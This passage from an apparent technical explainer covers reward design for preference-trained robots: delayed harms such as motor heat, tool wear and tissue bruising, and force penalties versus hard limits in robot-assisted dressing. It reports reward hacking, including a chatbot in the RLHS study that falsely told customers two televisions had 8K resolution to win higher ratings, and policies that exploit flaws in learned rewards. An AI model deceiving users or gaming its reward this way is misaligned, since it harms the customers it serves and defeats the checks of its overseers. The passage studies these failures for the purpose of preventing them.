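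The engineer could also show the force beside the video, as a number or a moving bar. Tian and colleagues offer indirect support for this in a study that measured badminton players' grip with a glove containing 864 sensors. Twelve learners who received guidance based on such measurements improved by 0.72 levels on a four-level scale, while twelve who were told only their current level improved by 0.05. But the study tested learners, not raters, and any specific advice might have worked better than none.

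A force display could help raters judge trade-offs below the force limit, such as whether a clean arm at 12 newtons is better than a faint streak at 4. It isn't much use for enforcing the limit itself, since an engineer who knows the limit can write it by hand. It also needs the same sensor as a written penalty, so it saves no hardware. The people who disliked giving feedback in newtons may not find newtons any easier to read, so a bar showing how close the force is to the limit might work better.

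An engineer can test in an afternoon whether raters use such a display properly. The test needs a few dozen pairs of clips with known forces, including some pairs in which the clips look identical and some in which the harsher robot leaves the cleaner arm. Only half the raters see the display. If the raters without it choose the gentler clip half the time when the clips look identical, and less than half the time when the harsher robot leaves a cleaner arm, comparisons of video alone will not protect the patient. If the raters with the display still choose the cleaner arm when the force is uncomfortable, force should stay in the written part of the reward.

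## Harm that appears after the clip ends

Clips in the 2017 experiments lasted a second or two, and a lot of harm takes longer than that to appear. A rater can see a patient wince during a bed bath, but a bruise may not show until the next day. A clip may show the danger coming, as when a car is heading for a wall, or it may show nothing because the damage is building up inside a motor or under the skin. The fault may also be so rare that no clip is likely to contain it. A remedy for one of these problems often does not help with the others.

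### A car heading for a wall

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before impact. In the other, the car swerves out of an imminent crash and escapes with a scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the swerve. The usual version of the Bradley–Terry model predicts the opposite, because it adds up only the reward inside each clip, and the first clip contains no collision.

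That sum is called the *partial return*. The paper proposes that people judge by *regret* instead, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(R + V(\text{end})\big)$$

Here *R* is the reward inside the clip, and *V* is the return from driving as well as possible from a given point onwards. The formula for choices stays the same, except that people are now more likely to choose the clip with less regret. Suppose a scrape loses 1 point, a crash loses 10 and safe driving loses none.

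| | Heading for the wall | Swerving with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best return from the start | 0 | −1 |
| Reward inside the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Best return from the end | −10 | 0 |
| Regret | 10 | 0 |
| Chance of being chosen, by partial return | 73% | 27% |
| Chance of being chosen, by regret | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

The swerving car has no regret because a scrape was the best it could still manage.

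To test the two models, the researchers taught 50 people a delivery game in which a van gains 50 points at its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and loses points for every move, then collected 1,812 comparisons. The regret model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57% (an average loss of 0.57), compared with about 54% (0.62) for partial return and 50% (0.69) for guessing. Regret did better, but neither model predicted people well. When the difference between two clips' total rewards was held constant, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more.

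The regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best available behaviour. Anyone can see that a van is about to hit a sheep, but a rater who doesn't know how far a car travels while braking may not realise that a crash has become unavoidable.

### When the algorithm assumes the wrong model

Most algorithms assume that raters judge by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if raters judge by regret instead, the network learns how much each action loses compared with the best one. In the example, the network gives −10 to the moment when braking becomes too late and 0 to the impact, because by then the car has no better option.

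Training on these numbers as if they were rewards does little harm. If they are exact, the best policy is the same as under the true reward, and the policy learns faster because the raters foresee the crash, so the penalty comes with the mistake instead of seconds later. But the numbers depend on the car. If engineers fit better brakes, the network will still penalise the car at the point where the old brakes could no longer have prevented a crash, whereas a penalty on the impact would remain correct.

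Small errors in the network can do more damage. The best action in every situation should score exactly 0, but comparisons between clips of equal length can't set that level, as the wiping arm showed. If the car can drive in a loop whose scores add up to more than zero, it gets the highest total by circling forever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, it gets the highest total by ending the task, even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues compared training on the scores with choosing the highest-scoring action, in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. Adding steps worth 0 after the end of a task reduces the bias but does not remove it.

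The opposite mismatch could be worse. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues told their Qbert raters to judge only what happened on screen. Raters who followed such an instruction for the two cars would prefer the one heading for the wall, and an algorithm that assumed regret would infer that this car had made the better decision. An algorithm that assumed partial return would correctly infer that scrapes are bad. It could also learn to avoid the wall if another clip showed a crash, because once the learned reward penalizes crashes, reinforcement learning can find which actions lead to them.

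Engineers can try to influence how raters judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to do this, mostly in the delivery game. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret moved their choices towards that measure, but this requires the true reward, which is unknown in practice. Teaching people to calculate one of the measures also worked. When they then moved to a new spaceship game, those trained on partial return still followed it, but those trained on regret did not, perhaps because they were tired. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some settings. An engineer should therefore tell raters to consider what would happen next, and include a few pairs like the two cars to check that they do.

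A car that runs a red light without meeting anyone loses nothing, so the formula above assigns no regret to the risk it took. A fuller version of the regret model scores each action by its average result, and so counts the risk. For safety, raters need to judge the decision the same way, even when the clip ends well.

### Heat that builds up for 19 minutes

Instructions don't help if the clip shows no sign of the harm. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot walked at 1 metre per second with 5 kilograms on its back. Its policy was trained with an ordinary hand-written reward. After 19 minutes a motor overheated and the robot shut down.

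An extra 10 watts of heating raises a motor's temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds, but by roughly 20 degrees in the long run. A two-second clip would not show this heating. It would show the robot walking in a crouch, but a rater would need to know that crouching strains the motors. Longer clips are hardly practical. Each would have to last 19 minutes to include the shutdown, so 700 comparisons of two clips each would contain more than 440 hours of walking.

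The original written reward had failed too, although it penalized joint power and uneven power between joints. Penalizing temperature is difficult because a training run lasts only seconds, during which the temperature barely changes. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) added such a penalty using a simulation of the motors' heat. With a 3-kilogram load, its robot walked for 27 minutes instead of 7, but it moved too cautiously even when its motors were cool. A follow-up, *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026), adds a second policy that adjusts the walk as the motors warm up.

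Ségas and colleagues penalised the temperature that each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking in the same way:

1. They recorded two runs of more than four hours each and fitted a model of how heat flows between the 12 motors, the body and the air. On 21 other recordings, some from a second robot, its average error was below 1 °C.
2. During training, the system averages each joint's squared torque and speed over about a second.
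3. From these averages, the model calculates the 12 final temperatures, which takes microseconds.
4. The reward subtracts a penalty that depends mainly on the hottest motors, because one overheated motor is enough to stop the robot.

The new policy walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out, and its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown temperature. The comparison includes only one run of each policy, but the room was 4 °C warmer during the new policy's run. A simpler penalty may work nearly as well. In simulation with the same load, penalising squared torque lowered the hottest predicted temperature from 131 °C to 80 °C, and a penalty based on the heat model lowered it to 72 °C. Both penalties made the robot follow speed commands less accurately on stairs.

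### Tools that wear out and tissue that bruises

Mechanical wear is also hard to see, because a part can break after thousands of loads that each leave no mark. Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, trained a robot arm to push an object and open a door with plastic tools. They estimated the damage from each run with Miner's rule, a standard formula in engineering:

$$D = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N_k}$$

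Here *n* is the number of times the tool bears a given stress, and *N* is the number of times it could bear that stress before breaking. The tool should fail when the sum of *n*/*N* over all stress levels reaches 1. Suppose one run loads the tool ten times at a stress it could bear 20,000 times, and once at a stress it could bear 1,000 times. Each run then adds 0.0005 + 0.001 = 0.0015 to the sum, so the tool should last about 667 runs. The single hard load does twice as much damage as the ten mild ones together.

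After each run, a simulator calculated the stress throughout the tool, and the reward included a bonus for a long predicted tool life. The arm earned the bonus only if it completed the task, because otherwise it could maximize the tool's predicted life by never touching anything with it. The table shows how many times real tools did the job before breaking, averaged over three trials.

| Task | Tool | Reward for the task only | With the bonus for tool life |
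|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 1 | 844 | 1,682 |
| Pushing an object | 2 | 281 | over 900 |
| Opening a door | 1 | 611 | over 1,900 |
| Opening a door | 2 | 522 | 824 |

Wu and colleagues cut notches in the tools to make them break sooner, so only the ratios are informative. They also tried minimising torque alone, which had worked fairly well for the walking robot. In simulation this did poorly on one of the four tools, because a contact that needs little torque can still concentrate stress where the tool is weak. A penalty on an early sign of damage helps only if that sign predicts the damage.

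Researchers have not settled which measure of a grasp to use as a sign of damage to living tissue. Barrie, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *An in vivo analysis of safe laparoscopic grasping thresholds for colorectal surgery*, gripped pig colons with forces from 10 to 70 newtons for 5 to 60 seconds and examined the muscle under a microscope. They measured the load as force added up over time. But *How Safe Are the Laparoscopic and Robotic Graspers?* cites a study that found no link between the length of a grasp and the damage. Gripping at 70 newtons for 5 seconds adds up to 350 newton-seconds, less than the 600 from gripping at 10 newtons for a minute. If peak pressure causes the injury, a penalty on force added up over time would therefore teach a surgical robot to grip hard and briefly.

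### How discounting shrinks delayed harm

A written reward can measure a delayed harm correctly and still have almost no effect on the policy. At 20 steps per second, the rate of the wiping arm, discounting leaves this much of a penalty:

| Delay before the harm | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 82% | 98% |
| 10 seconds | 13% | 82% |
| 1 minute | 0.0006% | 30% |
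| 10 minutes | practically nothing | 0.0006% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of a million points one minute away counts for about 6 points now. A factor closer to 1 preserves more of the penalty but makes training harder, because the algorithm has to work out which of thousands of earlier actions caused the harm. Learned rewards have the same problem, since training usually discounts them too. Penalising the predicted temperature avoids this because the penalty arrives within about a second of the strain that causes the heat.

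### A fault that occurs once in 100 hours

Seven hundred comparisons between pairs of two-second clips cover 2,800 seconds of behaviour, or about 47 minutes. If a brief fault occurs at random, on average once every 100 hours, the chance that it appears in that footage is about 0.8%. But a machine that works eight hours a day would have the fault about every 12 days.

If raters see no faults in 47 minutes of clips, an engineer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only faults that happen more often than about once every 16 minutes. To have a 95% chance of seeing the 100-hour fault, raters would need to watch 300 hours of clips. That would take 270,000 comparisons, or about 270 hours of work at the pace of the 2017 contractors. These figures are optimistic because much of the footage comes from earlier versions of the policy.

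A hand-written reward scores every step of training, not just the steps in the clips. Hopper practised its backflip for about 70 hours, long enough for a 50% chance of at least one fault that occurs on average once in 100 hours, and engineers can run many simulations at once. But the simulator has to be able to produce the fault, and the reward needs a term for it. The penalty must also be large. At 20 steps per second, 100 hours is 7.2 million steps, so a 1,000-point penalty for one fault lowers the average reward by only 0.00014 points per step. If the risky behaviour gains 0.001 points per step, the policy will keep taking the risk.

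If engineers can foresee a fault, it's better to stage it than to wait for it. They can start the simulator just before the fault, record what happens and show raters the clips. The fault will be far more common in the clips than in real life, but that does no harm, because raters only need to judge how bad it is. The policy must still train in conditions where the fault can occur, or it won't learn to avoid the fault. A search for situations that expose weaknesses, like the one He and Dragan used for lane merging, may find faults nobody has thought of.

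### Showing raters how things turned out

The best experiment on delayed outcomes used chatbots that give advice, not machines that move. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots to help customers choose products, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could not. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, ask about it and then decide whether to buy.

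The chatbots were based on two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In the standard version, it judged the service right after the conversation. In the *hindsight* version, it was first told how the decision had turned out, for example whether the television really had 8K resolution.

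The researchers measured satisfaction and true utility separately. Utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. When the chatbot was trained on immediate judgements, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When it was trained on judgements made with hindsight, both measures rose, and the chatbot said that no product was suitable.

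They then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning the outcome.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor safety check. People liked the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what had happened. However, a language model supplied all the training judgements instead of people.

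The lesson, that a rater who judges before seeing the outcome can reward behaviour that only looks good, should apply to machines too. For the car, the engineer can simply let the simulator run a few more seconds and show the crash, either in a longer clip or as a separate ending. A separate ending may be better, because longer clips make it harder for the network to identify which moment caused the poor rating, as Taranovic and colleagues found with manipulation tasks.

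Hidden damage is harder to find than the outcome in the shop, which meant looking up a feature in a table, because a robot's simulator would have to model heat, wear or bruising. An engineer who has such a model can usually write the penalty directly, as Ségas and colleagues did. Showing raters the result is still useful when the damage has to be weighed against something else, such as a cleaner arm against a small bruise.

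Liang and colleagues' argument that simulated outcomes can be somewhat inaccurate applies to chatbots but not to robots. It relies on the chatbot's words having no effect on the errors, so that the chatbot gains nothing by trying to exploit them. A robot's actions do affect what the simulator predicts, so if the simulator underestimates the damage from a certain grip, training will favour that grip.

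### Learning safety limits from people

Even if raters recognise a danger, a single learned reward lets the policy trade safety for speed. Some methods therefore learn safety as a separate constraint, so that no amount of reward can make up for a violation. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes two main approaches. One collects different kinds of preference label for the task and for safety, then fits a reward to the task labels and a constraint to the safety labels. The other infers the constraint from demonstrations and assumes that the task reward is already known. The paper argues that people's preferences usually mix several goals in unknown proportions, so its method tries to learn safety from these mixed preferences.

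With separate labels, an engineer could ask raters which car drove better and which drove more safely. This would help with the wall, but they can't tell which clip is safer if the difference is a hot motor.

Demonstrations can contain knowledge that a clip does not show. Suppose a surgeon holds the bowel with 10 newtons, although 40 would grip it more securely. An algorithm that knows the reward for a secure grip can infer that something makes higher forces unacceptable, even though the injury would appear only days later. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) study this kind of inference in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, and aim for a policy that is neither too cautious nor willing to take unsafe steps for more reward. In the surgical example, the inference would work only if the recordings included force and the surgeon's habits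 were right. The algorithm might also forbid a safe grip because no surgeon used it.

If engineers already know a limit, they can write it by hand instead of learning it from human comparisons. The Go2 shuts down at about 86 °C, so a team could require every predicted final temperature to stay below 80 °C. Ségas and colleagues used a weighted penalty instead and had to try several weights. The smallest weight did worse than the plain torque penalty. The largest added only a few degrees of margin and made the robot less accurate on stairs, rough ground and downhill slopes.

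## Robot-assisted dressing, where written and learned rewards are combined

Most rewards are sums, so an engineer can decide separately for each term whether to write it or learn it from comparisons. Dressing a person calls for both. People can see how far a sleeve has gone up an arm, but this is hard for a program to measure because cloth folds, stretches and hides the arm. A robot can measure how hard it pulls, but that force is barely visible in video. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a learned reward for progress with a written penalty for force.

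### Progress from comparisons, force from a sensor

The robot grips a garment at the shoulder and pulls the sleeve up a person's arm while the arm moves. Hao and colleagues first trained a policy in simulation on a written reward, mainly for the length of arm covered. But the simulator models the forces in cloth poorly, and the simulated people hold still. The researchers therefore ran the policy on eight real people, recorded 192 attempts and used the recordings to improve the policy.

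The written progress term needed the position of the cloth, which was available only in simulation. Hao and colleagues replaced the term with a network fitted to 8,000 comparisons of still images, none of them made by a person. A vision-language model labeled 4,000 by choosing which of two images was closer to having the jacket on the arm. A timing rule labeled the rest by always choosing the later of two images from the same attempt. The rule works while the sleeve moves steadily up the arm but gives wrong labels when the sleeve snags, and the model's labels are noisy when the images are ambiguous. In a small test with three people, using both sets of labels produced a policy that covered 87% of the arm on average, compared with 84% for the model's labels alone and 77% for the timing rule alone.

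These comparisons save the engineer from having to track cloth, but they contain nobody's opinion about how it should feel to be dressed. The full reward at each step is

$$r = r_{\text{learned}} - 0.1 \left[\min\left(1, \frac{f}{8}\right)\right]^2$$

where *f* is the force at the gripper in newtons. At 4 newtons the penalty is 0.1 × 0.25, so the reward changes by −0.025. At 8 newtons it changes by −0.1, and at any greater force it still changes by −0.1.

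Hao and colleagues chose 8 newtons because 95% of the forces in their recordings were below it. The penalty therefore varies among ordinary forces but is the same for the highest 5%, where injuries are most likely. A gain of more than 0.1 in the learned reward outweighs the penalty however hard the robot pulls. They also clip the total reward to between −1 and 1, which can remove the penalty's effect altogether. If the learned reward is 1.2, the total is 1 whether the robot applies no force or 80 newtons.

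Capping the penalty prevents one faulty reading from dominating the reward. This robot's readings are noisy because it estimates force from the torques in its joints. But a capped penalty can only encourage comfort, and in the trials a rule outside the reward protected participants by ending an attempt if the force exceeded 18 newtons. Participants could also ask to stop at any time.

### Twelve people and 264 attempts

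The main study had 12 participants, aged 21 to 39, who waved, scratched their heads or used a phone while the robot dressed them. The new policy covered 85% of the arm on average over 168 attempts. The other 96 attempts used either the original policy, which relied only on vision, or an older method that filters out actions likely to need too much force.

In matched attempts, the new policy covered more of the arm than either alternative. On average, participants agreed that its force was appropriate and the process was comfortable, while they typically rated the alternatives between neutral and "somewhat agree".

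The policy covered only 60% of the arm when people lowered their arms, its worst result. In that position, the sleeve hid most of the arm from the camera, and some participants pulled hard on the garment and gripper. Hao and colleagues suspect that the training recordings contained few such pulls because the garments used in training had wide or stretchy sleeves. If so, the policy could learn little about these forces from a penalty.

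It isn't clear how much the penalty contributed to these results. The new policy also received force readings as input and learned from real recordings, and the researchers did not test an otherwise identical version without the penalty.

### Why a penalty is not a limit

Suppose the sleeve catches on the elbow. A gentle pull of 6 newtons leaves it there, and a hard pull of 30 newtons drags it past. The learned reward is 0.2 for the gentle pull and 0.5 for the hard one. The table shows the total reward for each pull under each rule, without clipping.

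| Rule | Gentle pull, 6 N | Hard pull, 30 N | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped penalty | 0.14 | 0.40 | hard |
| Same penalty without the cap | 0.14 | −0.91 | gentle |
| No cap, and learned reward of 2 for the hard pull | 0.14 | 0.59 | hard |
| Limit of 18 N, and learned reward of 2 for the hard pull | 0.20 | not allowed | gentle |

Removing the cap helps until the learned reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty again, but no learned reward can outweigh the limit. This difference matters because the engineer doesn't choose the learned reward's values and may not know how large they can become.

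A larger penalty weight can make a robot safer but also keep it from learning its task. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) describes a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for running but must limit a safety cost. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred very high safety costs, while with a weight of 5 it avoided them but never learned to earn reward. The paper's algorithm adjusts the weight automatically to meet the limit, but *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) notes that most work on constrained locomotion still uses fixed weights.

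According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty such as a square typically matches a constraint exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. For example, if each newton above the limit earns 1 extra point and the penalty is a weight times the square of the excess, the best policy exceeds the limit by 0.5 newtons with a weight of 1 and by 0.05 newtons with a weight of 10. No finite weight brings the excess to zero.

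Sometimes no weight gives the result the engineer wants. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, notes that weighted sums can miss some of the best trade-offs. Suppose three policies cover 50%, 70% and 100% of the arm with peak forces of 2, 6 and 10 newtons. If the weight, here the penalty per newton, is below 7.5 percentage points of coverage, the third policy scores higher than the second. If it is above 5 points, the first scores higher than the second. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so the second policy never scores highest. If the engineer instead limits peak force to 8 newtons and maximizes coverage, the second policy is chosen.

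To protect the patient, the limit on force must also hold at every step. Many algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning limit only the average over a run, and an average force below 8 newtons allows 99 steps at 5 newtons and one at 300.

The older dressing method in the study comes from *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which trained a model on real recordings to predict the force that each possible action would cause. The robot samples a set of actions, discards those with a predicted force above the limit and takes the remaining one that its vision-based policy ranks highest. Sun and colleagues compared this filter with other methods in simulation, where the limit was 40 in the simulator's own units.

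| Method | Share of arm covered | Average force violation |
|---|---|---|
| Vision only | 0.77 | 45.5 |
| Penalty, whole policy retrained | 0.58 | 7.5 |
| Penalty, only a correction to the policy trained | 0.77 | 24.6 |
| Constraint enforced during training | 0.52 | 4.8 |
| Filter on predicted force | 0.74 | 2.7 |

The filter had the smallest violations and covered nearly as much of the arm as vision alone. It needed only 225 training attempts in the test simulator, compared with about 8,000 for each method that used a penalty or a constraint in training. But the simulated people in these tests kept their arms still. When Hao and colleagues tested the filter in a simulator with moving arms, it covered 37% of the upper arm, almost the same as vision alone, while their own policy covered 64%. They explain that force is harder to predict when the arm may move.

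The filter's limit can also be exceeded, because if every sampled action is predicted to exceed it, the robot takes the one with the lowest predicted force. A limit on measured force, such as the 18-newton stop, doesn't depend on a prediction, but it acts only after the force has risen. A careful engineer would use both, along with a penalty for discomfort below the limit, since a limit alone treats 5 newtons and 17 newtons the same.

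### Learning a correction to a written reward

Hao and colleagues divided the work by quantity, with one part of the reward for progress and the other for force. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), a written reward covers as much of the task as the engineer can manage, and comparisons teach a network to correct it:

$$r = r_{\text{written}} + r_{\text{correction}}$$

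The algorithm fits a learned correction so that the sum of the written reward and the correction predicts people's choices. For a simulated walker, the written reward only penalised leaning, so the walker had to learn to move forward from the comparisons. For a robot arm, the written reward might be the distance from the hand to an object.

A rough written reward makes early training far more efficient, because the arm soon moves towards the object and raters have something worth comparing. On a button-pressing task, a program made the comparisons and was wrong 10% of the time. A standard preference method succeeded in 16% of runs, or 99% when it started from a written reward. When the program was wrong 15% of the time, the success rates fell to 2% without the written reward and 46% with it.

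Cao and colleagues also transferred policies from simulation to a real arm. A program made the comparisons here too. In the hardest task, picking up a cube and carrying it to a target, the policy trained with a written reward as a starting point succeeded 95% of the time after 800,000 training steps, while the one trained on comparisons alone never succeeded. On two easier tasks, the final gap was only 5 percentage points.

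In the one test with human raters, five volunteers made 400 comparisons of an arm opening a window. The interface showed each clip's return under the task's true reward, as a guide for close cases. In comparisons like one shown in the paper, most volunteers still chose the clip with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. The policy trained on these choices learned faster and succeeded more often than the one that didn't start from a written reward, so the choices were useful even though some contradicted the true reward.

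A correction can also cancel the written reward. Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of a written reward so that it favoured the wrong behaviour, and with the correction the arm still learned to press the button every time. This helps if the written reward is wrong, but it is dangerous if the written reward is a force penalty that raters cannot check.

Suppose the written part of the reward is the dressing robot's penalty, and raters compare two 50-step clips that look the same, one at 4 newtons and one at 8. The penalties differ by 0.075 per step, or 3.75 over the clip, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 98% of raters will choose the gentler clip. But raters who can't see the force will split evenly between the clips. To match their choices, the learned correction must add back 0.075 at each step of the harsher clip. The network can easily learn this because it receives the written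 reward as an input.

Hao and colleagues avoided this by fitting the learned reward separately and adding the penalty afterwards. The network could still learn from the comparisons to reward something associated with high force, but it could not learn to cancel the penalty directly.

A more cautious correction changes the written reward only where people disagree with it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, compare runs of the newly trained policy with runs of a trusted but imperfect one. If the written reward already ranks a pair as the rater does, the algorithm keeps the correction close to zero for both runs. Otherwise, it tends to lower the rejected run's reward rather than raise the preferred run's, on the assumption that most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high. On a set of reward-hacking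 benchmarks with simulated choices, this matched or beat the other methods tested, including the simpler correction that Cao and colleagues use. But it would not protect a force penalty, because the algorithm would treat the penalty as a mistake whenever a rater happened to choose the clip with more force.

### Taking over from the robot

Comparisons can also shape a policy without a learned reward function. In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a person watches a real robot arm and takes over with a hand controller when it is about to do something wrong. Each takeover gives a comparison in which the person's action is preferred to the one the policy had proposed in the same situation. The robot also earns 1 point if an image classifier judges the task complete, and nothing otherwise.

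Training combines an ordinary reinforcement learning update, which makes success more likely, with a second update that moves the policy's actions towards what the person did and away from what the person rejected. A *gate*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the second update in each situation. Its target is 0.5 if the person's action and the policy's current action seem equally likely to lead to success, and higher if the person's action seems better. Where nobody has intervened, training pushes the gate towards zero.

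One task was to press a bell from above without hitting it from the side and tipping it over.

| Training method | Success at pressing the bell |
|---|---|
| Task reward and takeovers, with the learned gate | 100% |
| Task reward and takeovers, with the gate fixed at 0.5 | 76% |
| Takeovers without learning from the task reward | 34% |

The takeovers could not replace the task reward, probably because they show what to do only in situations where someone stepped in. On harder tasks, the full method pushed a ball successfully in 70% of attempts, compared with 46% for the best alternative. The difference was much smaller for moving a bag of sand, where the full method succeeded in 68% of attempts, compared with 66%.

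Taking over from the robot prevents harm immediately, unlike comparing recordings. But afterwards the robot works alone and the preferences only influence its behaviour, so the force it applies still needs a separate limit.

### Comparing one quality at a time

Raters who are asked only which clip is better have to weigh everything at once. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put toast on a plate. In one run it uses a spatula but drops the toast, and in another it succeeds by picking up the toast with its fingers. Raters may reasonably disagree about which run is better overall, but not about which is more hygienic.

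Their raters therefore compare two runs on several named qualities, such as speed, carefulness or hygiene. The researchers fix the list of qualities on some tasks and let raters add to it on others. A single network learns to score a run on any named quality. The policy then learns from recorded runs labelled with these scores, and at test time the user asks it for high scores on the qualities they want.

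Torne and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a real robot arm, running each policy 20 times per task. In the table, the overall choices come from the same kind of method with one question per pair. The imitation policy copies demonstrations and successful runs.

| Task | Named qualities | Overall choices | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
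| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The paper's headline gain of 38 percentage points is the difference between the averages for named qualities and imitation on these four tasks, although the abstract's wording also covers two simulated tasks. The bowl task favours named qualities because a policy with only one overall score cannot be told which bowl to use. Without that task, the gain is about 33 points. In one of the simulated tasks, the gain over overall choices was only 5 points.

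Having more labels does not explain most of the difference, since raters gave about as many overall choices as judgements of named qualities, except for the shorts. Each judgement of a named quality took a little over half as long as an overall choice, because raters could make several after watching a pair once.

Torne and colleagues do not use a written reward, but one would help with some of the qualities they list. A clock can measure speed more cheaply and accurately than a rater, and a force sensor can check part of what people mean by carefulness. Raters can then focus on hygiene and plating quality.

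### Putting two rewards on one scale

The effect of a 0.1 weight on the force penalty depends on the size of the learned reward, which in turn depends on how consistent the labels are. A full sleeve earns 1 point more than half a sleeve if raters prefer it 73% of the time, and 2.9 points more if they prefer it 95% of the time. Even if patients are equally sensitive to force in both cases, the same weight therefore counts almost three times as much in the first case as in the second.

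The dressing robot's timing rule makes the problem worse because its labels are perfectly consistent. Training can always fit such labels a little better by widening the gap in reward, so only conflicting labels from the vision-language model and the end of training limit the size of the learned reward. Another training run could weight progress against force differently.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, had a similar problem with a simulated off-road vehicle. They normalised a written reward and a learned one, then added them together, giving the learned one a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Three people compared the drives without knowing which policy had produced them. Doubling the weight reduced the policy's approval score from 33% to 23% when the researchers had trained the learned reward only to predict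 choices, but raised it from 68% to 82% when training had also kept the learned reward small and smooth. Normalising the two rewards did not determine the best weight, so an engineer needs to try several weights and look at the driving.

For force, the engineer can instead calculate the learned reward on recorded attempts, find the most that a hard pull increases it, and set the penalty higher than that. This gives comfort a sensible weight, but the limit is still necessary because new behaviour may increase the learned reward by more.

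### Counting the same thing twice

Nayak and colleagues' written reward already penalised driving close to obstacles and encouraged smooth paths. Their raters also gave safe clearance and smoothness as reasons for their choices, so the combined reward counted both qualities twice. If the raters' choices already struck the right balance between speed and clearance, counting clearance twice makes the vehicle too cautious. The overlap did no obvious harm in this experiment. Success rose from 67.5% with the written reward alone to 77.5% with both rewards, and the average path became slightly shorter.

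The dressing robot's written and learned rewards overlap less, because its comparisons concern progress and its reward network receives no force readings. In other tasks, an engineer can remove the double counting by fitting a learned correction so that its sum with the written reward matches the comparisons. The correction then adds only what the written reward lacks, but it can also cancel a penalty for something raters can't see. To avoid both problems, the engineer can include in the sum only the written terms that raters can judge, such as clearance from an obstacle, and add the others, such as force, after fitting.

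### Gaps between the two parts

A combined reward can still miss problems that neither part measures. The dressing robot's penalty covers force at the gripper, not a twisted shoulder or a seam digging into the skin. Its learned reward comes from images in which the gripper is usually nearer the shoulder when dressing is further along. A policy might therefore earn reward by moving the gripper up the arm while the sleeve stays bunched at the elbow. The penalty would not prevent this, because a loose sleeve puts little force on the gripper.

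New comparisons could correct this mistake because a person can see a bunched sleeve, but the timing rule could not, since it would rank the later image higher even if only the gripper had moved. Detecting a twisted shoulder would require another measurement or a complaint from the person wearing the jacket.

To find such gaps, an engineer should record the learned reward and the penalty separately and compare both with an outcome that neither uses. Hao and colleagues measured the length of each participant's arm that was covered after every attempt. If the learned reward rises over training but the covered length doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting a flaw in the learned reward. If the covered length rises but participants' comfort ratings fall, the written penalty is probably missing a term.
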